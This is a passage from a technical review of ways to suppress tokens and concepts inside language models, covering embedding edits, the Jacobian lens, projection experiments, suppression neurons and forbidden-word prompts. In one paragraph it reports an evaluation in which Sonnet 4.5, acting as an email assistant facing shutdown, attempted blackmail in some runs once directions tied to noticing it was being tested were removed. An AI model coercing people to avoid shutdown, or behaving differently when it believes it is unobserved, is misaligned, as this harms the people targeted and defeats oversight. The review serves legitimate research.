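The clearest benefit of adding EMBER is that Llama relearned much less of the erased knowledge. The improvement on similar topics is harder to attribute to the vector edits, because Suslik and colleagues retuned RMU and CRISP for each combination. EMBER may have helped partly by allowing gentler settings for the other method. When the models had to write the answers themselves, the combination sometimes erased less. Gemma answered 2.1% of questions about the concept correctly after CRISP alone and 10.1% after CRISP with EMBER, while its accuracy on similar topics rose from 41.9% to 69.1%.

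The direction of the edit matters. Replacing the same input vectors with the vocabulary average lowered Llama's accuracy on concept questions only to 69.6%, and random noise lowered it only to 76.9%.

### Side effects on edited tokens, and what EMBER leaves in place

Suslik and colleagues tested for side effects by having a language model write a prompt for each edited token that used the token in an unrelated context. The same language model then compared the edited model's answers with those from before the edit. The edited models gave incoherent answers mostly for tokens that are highly specific to the erased concept. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma, it could still answer a question about Prince Harry. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, it described the scent of a rose correctly but got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie. After they erased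 Halloween from Gemma, it responded to a request to explain the concept of a ghost by explaining the letter "A". These examples come from EMBER combined with other methods, and the same pattern appeared when those methods were used without EMBER.

Average scores for following instructions and fluency fell by at most 0.05 from about 1.95. But most test prompts probably contained none of the few changed tokens, so these averages could miss damage to them, just as perplexity can miss damage to rare strings.

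Erasing a concept is also different from making a token less likely. In a model with separate input and output matrices, EMBER leaves the output vector for "Hogwarts" unchanged, so any given final hidden state still produces the same logit for that token. The token becomes less likely only if the altered input vectors lead to a different final state. Suslik and colleagues measured answers to questions, not token probabilities. Conversely, a model that can't write "Hogwarts" may still retain all its information about the school and answer a multiple-choice question correctly by giving the letter.

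Gemma-2 normally uses the same vocabulary matrix for input and output, but the researchers edited only the input side and kept the original vectors for output. Anyone with the weights could undo the edit by copying the output vectors into the input matrix.

### Why changing output vectors can ruin text

Suslik and colleagues left the unembedding matrix alone because, in early experiments, even small changes to it severely degraded the generated text. They suggest this happened because the matrix has a direct role in prediction, but they give no figures and don't say how large the changes were.

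A more specific explanation may be that subtracting a feature from a token's output vector lowers the token's logit in some contexts and raises it in others. Lowering an improbable token's logit by 10 has almost no effect on other tokens, but raising it by 10 can increase the token's probability from 0.001% to 18%. A concept word could therefore start to appear in unrelated text. If this is the cause, the degradation comes from the direction of the edit, and replacing the vector with the average should avoid it.

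Two other studies changed all output vectors at once and still obtained usable text. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a matrix $M$ and replaced each output vector $w_t$ with $w_t + \epsilon M w_t$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. In the smallest GPT-2, this lowered the measured probability of toxic text from 52.0% to 12.9%, but raised the perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger GPT-2, from 25.5 to 36.9. In GPT-2 Large, adding a fixed learned offset to each token's logit left more toxicity than changing the vectors (15.4% compared with 8.9%), but the text had a lower perplexity (18.3 compared with 28.3).

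He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, changed the matrix only temporarily, to correct behaviour such as refusing harmless requests. They compared final hidden states for good and bad answers and found a few directions along which the differences vary most. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the change to the logits is

$$-\alpha\, W B B^\top h ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Qwen3-4B, four of six scores on mathematics and science tests stayed within 1.1% of the unedited model's. The setting against agreeing with users' false claims lowered the mathematics score by 5.2% and raised the science score by 3.8%.

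These results don't refute the warning about small changes. He and colleagues applied their correction only at selected positions, and both methods are equivalent to a linear change in the final hidden state. They shift many tokens' logits together, so they generally can't lower just one token's logit, which editing that token's own vector can do.

### The directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least

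Edits that act through the hidden state need directions that don't disturb other tokens. In the ten models that Xu tested, changes along the directions that barely move the logits affected predictions more than random changes did, even though these directions seem an obvious choice. Xu found them with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which gives perpendicular directions $v_i$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ and a pattern $a_i$ of changes across the vocabulary. Moving the final state a distance $\epsilon$ along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\epsilon \sigma_i a_i$, so a small singular value means a small total change.

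Xu sorted the directions by singular value and divided them into 20 bands of equal size. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the bottom band contains 205 directions. To remove a band, Xu replaced the state's component in that band with an average over 512 documents, then measured predictions in 1,024 others.

For changes of a given length, removing the middle bands affected predictions least, while removing the top or bottom band affected them more than random directions did. Removing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine of the ten models, compared with 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the bottom band. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the bottom band raised the loss more (0.79 nats compared with 0.60). Removing the top band affects predictions by changing the logits a lot, whereas removing the bottom band changes them little.

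The explanation lies in which tokens move. For a small change, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. For a step along one singular direction, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}, \text{after}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^2 \sigma_i^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i) .$$

The sum of squared logit changes is $\epsilon^2 \sigma_i^2$, which weights all tokens equally. Dividing the divergence by this sum leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$, which doesn't contain the singular value. A direction can therefore have a small total effect on the logits across the vocabulary and still change the relative logits of the few tokens that are likely in the current context.

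Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering the logit of "glass" by 1 changes their probabilities to 88% and 12%, although the squared logit changes add up to only 2. Raising the logits of 10,000 tokens by 1 gives a total squared change of 10,000, but if those tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability, their share rises to less than 0.3%.

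For most bands, the change in prediction per unit of squared logit change was within about a factor of two of the value for random directions. It rose steeply in the last few bands and, in all ten models, was highest in the bottom band, at 12 to 38 times the random value. The bottom band also contained several times its 5% share of the squared difference between the vectors of the two leading tokens. When Xu flattened the predicted distribution so that more tokens became plausible, the bottom band lost its large effect, as this explanation predicts.

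Removing the bottom band changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes of the same length. For the median document, loss rose about as much as it did with random changes. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the average difference, so a test on a few prompts could easily miss the damage.

Some neurons that regulate a model's confidence write into these weak directions and act partly through the final normalisation. Xu held the normalisation scale fixed, so the measured effect on the prediction is direct.

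### Weak directions are not free room

Xu also used the bands to compress the unembedding matrix. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions did. Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on predictions, and removing the lowest 20%, raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did. The two rankings overlapped by at most 27%. So an edit can use some directions with little harm to predictions, but singular values alone are not enough to find them.

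This matters for editing methods that rely on small or confined changes to prevent side effects. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts changes to a null space, a set of directions chosen because changes along them should not affect other behaviour, and LEACE removes a concept with the smallest possible change. Xu argues that such safeguards protect predictions least along the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix, but did not test either method.

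The least-squares formula that Hakimi and colleagues use for neuron edits raises a similar concern. It divides the target vector's component along each singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, which gives extra weight to directions with small singular values. The formula minimises the total squared change across the vocabulary, so an error on "glass" counts the same as an equal error on a token that would never fit. An edit meant to suppress "cup" could have a small total error and still change the probability of "glass" considerably.

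## Removing a token's direction from the middle layers: the Jacobian lens

One can remove a token's direction from the hidden states instead of editing a matrix. This requires a vector that represents the token at the chosen layer. The token's output vector $w_t$ is a poor choice in early and middle layers because it fits only the final state, which is also why the logit lens often fails there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives each token its own direction at each layer.

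Removing a token's output vector from a middle layer can raise the token's probability, as the earlier model with two dimensions and four tokens shows. Suppose the state in a middle layer is (1, 2) and the later layers swap the two coordinates, so the final state is (2, 1) as before. The output vector for "doctor" is (1, 0). Removing that direction in the middle layer leaves (0, 2), which the later layers turn into (2, 0). The logit of "doctor" is still 2, but the logit of "nurse" has fallen from 2.2 to 1.6, so the probability of "doctor" rises from 44% to 55%. The middle-layer direction that the later layers turn into the output vector for "doctor" is (0, 1), and removing it lowers the probability of "doctor" to 24%.

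### How the lens finds a direction

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final states. A change at position $i$ can affect the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $j$. The derivative of one state with respect to the other is a matrix, called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

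$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,i}}\right], \qquad j \ge i .$$

Adding a small vector $d$ at layer $\ell$ therefore moves the final states by $J_\ell d$ on average. If we ignore the final normalisation, the logit of token $t$ changes by

$$w_t \cdot (J_\ell d) = v_{\ell,t} \cdot d , \qquad v_{\ell,t} = J_\ell^\top w_t .$$

The vector $v_{\ell,t}$ is the token's direction at layer $\ell$. These directions are the rows of $W J_\ell$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

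Averaging over many texts separates a word's general meaning from its use in one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" in a middle layer should raise the logit of "8". In most other texts, it makes the word "spider" more likely but doesn't raise the logit of "8". The average therefore keeps mainly the effect on "spider".

The average also includes later positions, so a token's direction reflects what the model may write later as well as its next token. In one test, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been inserted into its hidden states and asked it to report any it noticed. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question. The model did not write the word until the point in its answer where it reported the thought. The researchers tested many words this way, and the model reported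 the inserted word in most trials.

The two lenses differ most in the early and middle layers and agree in the last few. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and fragments such as "vah" in the layers below.

The researchers numbered layers from 0 to 100 by depth and worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below about layer 38, the Jacobian lens produced mostly noise. They don't know whether those layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. Between about layers 38 and 92, the top-ranked tokens often named concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. After that, they mostly matched the next token.

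### Exchanging one word for another

To remove a token's direction from a state $h$, we scale the direction to length 1, call it $\hat v$, and subtract the state's component along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v .$$

The researchers also swapped pairs of tokens. If the columns of $V$ are the directions for two tokens and $V^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $V$, then $c = V^+ h$ gives the amount of each direction in the state $h$. The edit swaps the two amounts to get $c'$ and adds $V(c' - c)$ to the state. The part of the state perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

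Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" while the model processed the prompt about legs changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The new answer became the most probable one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

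Exchanging the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers used the intermediate word to calculate the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that the exchange edited the answer directly, both exchanges should have worked at the same layers.

The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 exchanges produced the expected answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 exchanges between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. Exchanges mostly failed where the original word's direction was weak in the hidden state before the edit.

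An exchange can also change words that come before the target. When the first line of a couplet ended in "night", the model ended the second with "the coming fight". The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. Replacing it with the direction for "light" made the model write "morning light" instead.

The edit had almost no effect in other tasks. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about eight prose passages. When a passage was in Spanish, the model called it French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so someone who checked only fluency would have missed the side effect.

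These effects come from a small part of the hidden state. For 90 questions, the researchers found the vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part carried roughly 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

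### Removing the ten most active directions

A larger test removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. The researchers kept the directions of any tokens that were among the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run, so that the test would measure the effect on internal processing and not simply block the next word. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers, and a control removed random directions over the medium range.

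The heavy version reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step from nearly perfect to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the edit changed predictions much less. The predictions that did change often depended on context the model had to infer, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. At those positions, the edited model continued with something plausible but more generic.

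The researchers also tested the model on 14 tasks. Even the heavy version hardly affected five of them: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences were grammatical. On seven others, the edited Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the unedited Haiku 4.5. These were questions with several reasoning steps, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and trivia questions without answer options.

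The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The model did much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on these directions. The task results only partly support this, because removing the directions preserved performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions but greatly reduced it on free-form trivia. A multiple-choice benchmark could therefore miss much of the damage to a model's ability to produce facts.

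Removing the ten strongest directions only in layers 38 to 54 also changed the model's style. It still wrote fluently about its own experience or an imagined person's, but more flatly and mechanically. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect on style. In short stories, the edit reduced experiential language but lowered the rated quality only slightly.

### When removal makes a word more likely

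Removing a word's direction can also make the model more likely to write that word. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or one it did *not* describe. For 63 such items, they removed the direction for the implied concept, here "France", at different layers.

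Removing the direction in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to answer "France" to both questions, as a suppression method should. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, the model gave the forbidden answer about five times as often. Weakening another concept from the same category by the same amount raised the error rate only slightly.

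The model apparently uses the earlier representation of "France" to avoid saying it. Projecting out a word's direction at the wrong layers could therefore undermine an instruction to avoid that word. The effect of an edit at one layer also depends on what later layers write back, so researchers often repeat the projection across a range of layers.

### Removing false answers in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used projection to stop Minerva-7B-Instruct from repeating false claims. Minerva is an open model trained on Italian and English text. They wrote prompts containing false versions of 25 facts, each phrased in five ways. The model mostly corrected a false claim when the prompt asked for the truth, but it accepted 18 of the 25 when the prompt took the claim for granted and asked about something else. For example, one prompt asked how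 many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has.

Across all phrasings, the model made 29 errors. In 25 of them, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens at some layer between 19 and 29 of the model's 32. For these 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà removed the false answer's direction at every position in those layers and ran the model again. They then repeated the test with other directions.

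| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| True answer | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated token | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

Two people graded the answers for the false-answer and random directions without knowing which was which. Besides the 11 corrections, they counted five partial corrections, six answers that were no better and three that were worse. In those three, the model stopped answering a question to which it had previously given a wrong but informative answer. In 84% of the false-answer cases, the graders agreed on whether the answer was corrected. An automatic check, which tends to count too many corrections, found none for the other two directions.

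The random direction is a weak control because removing it hardly changes the state. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, the state's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the state's length. Its component along the false answer's direction is presumably much larger. The true answer's direction is a better control, because removing it changed 12 answers without correcting any. But removing the false answer's direction changed nearly twice as many answers, so this control doesn't fully match the size of the disturbance either.

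The sample is also effectively smaller than 25 prompts, because 18 of them use the same phrasing and some share a fact. Four concern the fact that the kidneys, not the liver, filter blood, and the edit corrected all four, out of 11 corrections in total. If we count facts instead of prompts, the edit corrected at least one answer for eight of 20 facts, and the random direction corrected none. In a sign test on these counts, chance alone would produce such a difference about 0.8% of the time. The effect is probably real for this model and this kind of prompt, but Davide and Collovà's estimate of a 44% success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 27 to 63% even before we allow for the shared facts.

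A further test used 116 prompts that the model already answered correctly and removed the direction of the true answer, which left no good alternative. The true answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with three for a random direction. The model often wrote the same sentence without the name, for instance saying that the Mona Lisa was the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter". GPT-3 gave a similarly empty answer when a penalty blocked "Paris".

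In these late layers, the plain output vector worked about as well as the Jacobian direction. The automatic check found the correct answer in 12 of the 25 new replies with the output vector and in 13 with the Jacobian direction. This fits the Anthropic researchers' finding that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens converge towards the end of a model. In earlier layers, removing Jacobian directions had a larger effect. On Anthropic's questions with an unstated intermediate step, it changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding logit-lens directions.

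### Words, concepts and imprecise directions

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, but many concepts need several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Removing the direction for "black" could affect the colour black as well as blackmail, just as banning the token "cat" blocks both "catatonic" and "catalogue".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a possible solution called the template lens. For each word, the researchers had a model write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for other words and adjusted for how much the states normally vary in each direction. Swapping the resulting directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer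 of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the directions for the names' first tokens did not. But the template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and it sometimes detects the coming answer too early instead of the intermediate concept.

A single concept can also activate many tokens. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) therefore questioned, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whether the roughly 25 active directions at a position represent 25 separate concepts. Later analyses suggested that a layer holds only one or two coherent ideas at a time. This makes it difficult to suppress a single token, because removing only the "shark" direction leaves related directions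 in place, while removing all of them may erase the whole idea.

The directions are also imprecise, because each is an average over a thousand texts and is unlikely to match exactly the direction the model uses in any one text. A person reading a ranked list can ignore a few irrelevant words, but a projection removes everything along the direction, including unrelated content, and may leave part of the target concept behind. Pushing harder against the direction to remove the rest would also increase the unrelated changes. The researchers add that some lists made no sense to them, and that a list can't show how concepts relate to one another.

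Outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude's weights. But Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to Dehaene and colleagues' collection.

### Changes in reasoning as well as wording

Banning "spider" at the output barely changes the probability of the answer "8", because "spider" had very little probability at that position. But editing the direction for "spider" in a middle layer can change the answer. Unlike a pure penalty, this edit can therefore have a large side effect even when the target token has a low probability.

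The most worrying example is the test that showed the malicious tendencies mentioned earlier. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and pretence. Over six versions of the scenario with 30 runs each, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs with the directions removed, the model still rejected blackmail on ethical grounds.

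Part of this effect may have come from the change in wording. The model reasons in writing before it acts, and the edit made it less likely to write words such as "fake" or "scenario". If the written reasoning no longer mentioned a test, that alone could change the rest of the answer. Banning the same 28 tokens from the output could have a similar effect, so comparing the two methods would help show how much of the change came directly from the hidden states.

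## How unedited models hold tokens down

Unedited language models also lower token probabilities, for instance when a prompt forbids a word. Certain attention heads and neurons do this. They keep working after an edit, so they also affect its result.

### Forbidden answers in Llama 2

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to trace this inside a model. The researchers gave Llama 2 chat models pairs of prompts that asked for a truthful one-word completion of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". One prompt in each pair forbade the right answer, "California", and the other forbade a wrong one, such as "Florida". In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average. Subtracting about 7 from that answer's logit alone would have the same effect.

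The final hidden state in this model is a sum of 1,057 vectors: the token's initial vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 feed-forward blocks. The researchers took one vector at a time from the run that forbade the right answer, swapped it into the sum from the other run, and recalculated the log-odds of the right answer. The rest of the sum stayed the same, so this measured only each component's direct effect on the output. Replacing the 35 strongest components together lowered the log-odds as much as replacing all 1,057. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 components, respectively. Some of the remaining components raised the log-odds of the right answer.

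Of the 35 components, 28 were attention heads. The ten strongest heads gave the forbidden word 20% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% for the other heads. They tended to lower the logit of whatever token they attended to. The strongest head gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, but another in the group gave it only 0.04%. The researchers could not fully explain how even one head selects its word.

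The suppression also affected similar tokens. If the most likely answers were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" usually made the model answer "Tennis". A penalty on "Football" alone would have produced "Futbol".

The mechanism could also suppress a word that the prompt had not forbidden. One head tended to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbade a different word. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers added two words to the prompt to describe the model as an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, a drop of 4.8 in log-odds, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the original output of the strongest suppressing head brought "California" back to 37.3%, and restoring three heads and four feed-forward blocks brought it back to 94.3%.

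A similar attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers found no such attack for the largest version, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail. Llama 2 is weak by current standards, so newer models may not make this mistake.

### Suppression neurons

Wang and colleagues did not examine the parts of the seven feed-forward blocks among their 35 components. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models with different random starting weights. Like Geva and colleagues, they scored each neuron's output vector against every token. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of one group of related tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One such neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers those of numbers between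 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

From about the middle of the model, neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens become more common with each layer. Near the very end, the number of suppression neurons rises sharply. All five models showed this pattern, as did five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It fits Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-2 mostly displaces a leading token by raising others, except in the last few layers.

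Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they lower, so a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active where a year is likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they correct the neurons that promote it.

Anyone editing neurons to suppress a token has to distinguish the neurons that promote it from those that suppress it. Switching off a suppression neuron makes its tokens more likely, and reversing its score for one of those tokens makes that token more likely.

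### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output vector was among the longest in the model, yet whose direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a long vector should serve some purpose, and a neuron in the last layer can only affect the output. Raising the neuron's activation made the predicted distribution flatter, so they called it an entropy neuron (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is).

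Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how this works. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. In the smallest GPT-2, these are roughly the last dozen of 768 directions. The neuron's vector barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the hidden state longer, and the final normalisation divides the state by its overall scale. If the neuron increases the scale by a factor $\tau$, every logit shrinks by the same factor, and the new probabilities are

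$$p_t' = \frac{p_t^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

Raising the sampling temperature, a common setting for making a model's output more varied, has the same effect. Doubling the scale takes a vector about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the state. The table compares this with a pure penalty that lowers the leading token equally far:

| Token | Before | Scale doubled | Pure penalty on the leading token |
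|---|---|---|---|
| Leading token | 90% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Second token | 9% | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| Third token | 1% | 7.4% | 3.0% |

Dividing all logits by the same number can't change their order, but it gives unlikely tokens a larger share of the probability than a pure penalty does. In real models the order may change slightly, because the unembedding matrix doesn't map these directions exactly to zero.

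To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in the smallest GPT-2 at their average activation, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount in both versions. For six entropy neurons, it changed much less when the scale was held constant. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the same mechanism by comparing GPT-2 models with and without normalisation.

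Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. In one text, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron limited the loss. The same neuron became more active when a passage of 100 tokens was immediately repeated. In such text, copying usually gives the right token, and the model becomes very confident. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the second by up to 70%.

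These neurons also change how much an edit lowers a token's logit. The final normalisation divides the whole last hidden state by its scale, including any vector the edit has added. An edit that lowers the target's logit by 4 in one context would lower it by only 2 where entropy neurons have doubled the scale. A penalty applied directly to the logits stays the same. An edit can also flatten the distribution by accident if it lengthens the state in the ignored directions.

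Not everything in these directions regulates confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some sparse autoencoder features there changed the entropy strongly through the normalisation, while others had almost no effect. Entropy neurons also don't explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that these neurons are largely the same before and after the additional training.

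### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues discovered a second kind of neuron that regulates confidence, this time by changing the logits directly. A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If $f_t$ is that frequency and $c$ is the strength of the push, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_t\, f_t^{\,c} .$$

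With $c = -0.1$, if one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's falls by about half. The effect covers the whole vocabulary, so a token can become less likely just because it is common. The researchers found such neurons in the last layers of Pythia and GPT-2 models.

When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards the general frequencies of tokens. One neuron in Pythia 410M caused this shift by suppressing common tokens. The model already predicted these tokens more often than their frequency justified, so lowering their probability brought its predictions closer to the true frequencies. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of neurons develops a particularly strong influence on rare tokens during training, with some raising the probability of these tokens and others lowering it.

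### Entropy neurons and copying from the prompt

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons limit copying from the prompt. Each prompt stated a false sentence and then repeated its beginning, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small open model, answered "English". After the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activation, it answered "Japanese".

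Such switches were rare. Of the answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, 0.4% changed to the false statement when the researchers fixed the entropy neurons, compared with 0.2% when they fixed random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, the figures were 2.5% and 0.3%. In Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, fixing the entropy neurons changed more answers than fixing about 99% of random sets did. The evidence was weaker for Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, where the corresponding figures were 91% and 92.5%.

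The experiment used greedy decoding, and shrinking all logits equally never changes the most probable token. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, or from fixed offsets that the normalisation doesn't rescale. Entropy neurons can influence which token is chosen, but only occasionally.

### When a prompt forbids a likely word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct obeys an instruction not to use a word. Each of 2,500 prompts had one expected answer, which the instruction forbade. The model still used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

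Rana then used the logit lens to follow these very likely words through the model's 28 layers. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 22, then rose whether or not the model went on to obey. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to an average of 22% at the output, but when it failed, the probability kept rising and reached 86%.

In the last layer, attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it failed. The feed-forward block raised the logit by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it failed. The model therefore obeyed mainly when the feed-forward block promoted the word less strongly. These figures cover only the word's own logit, and part of each change may have applied to other tokens' logits too.

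Forbidding a word can also make it more likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. Some of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, which is a case where the word remained likely.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reported a similar rebound in most of nine open models. They switched off attention heads one at a time and found that about 27% of the heads raise the forbidden word's probability and 30% lower it. But their main measure compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. A word that has just appeared may be more likely whether or not the prompt forbids it, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

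### Words that stay active inside

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after a psychological experiment in which people found it hard to avoid thinking of a white bear. The researchers looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by training simple classifiers to detect 17 concepts from the models' hidden states. Some prompts forbade a concept without naming it, for example by ruling out any mention of a large white mammal living in arctic regions. In Llama, the average classifier score was 0.14 when the prompt didn't refer to the concept, 0.55 when it forbade the concept without naming it and 0.77 when it asked the model to include it. The scores followed the same order in the other two models.

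The concept was thus easier to detect when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt left it out. But these scores come from averages over all token positions, including those of the instruction, which describes the concept. When the researchers used only the last position in Llama, the effect of a direct prohibition was strongest in the early layers and faded in later ones. The study found no general sign of the stronger human effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more prominent than simply thinking it does.

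The researchers then measured how close Llama's texts came in meaning to each concept:

| Instruction | Similarity to the concept | Texts that named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 | excluded |
| Do not mention it (indirect description) | 0.282 | excluded |
| Do not mention an unrelated concept | 0.299 | 12.3% |

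Texts written under a prohibition were slightly closer to the forbidden concept than texts written without instructions, but further from it than texts written under an unrelated prohibition, such as one against flowers. The small increase in closeness may therefore come from having any prohibition in the prompt, so it is poor evidence that the forbidden concept leaks into the text.

The researchers report that no text named a directly forbidden concept, but they had removed the texts that did. They analysed 375 texts for direct prohibitions, 33 fewer than the 408 for prompts without an instruction. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the model broke the rule about 8% of the time, almost as often as it named the concept without any instruction.

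The classifiers show only that information about the concept is present, and the model may not use it. Anthropic's experiment with "France" is stronger evidence that a token can be active inside the model without appearing in the output.

### Copying develops before suppression

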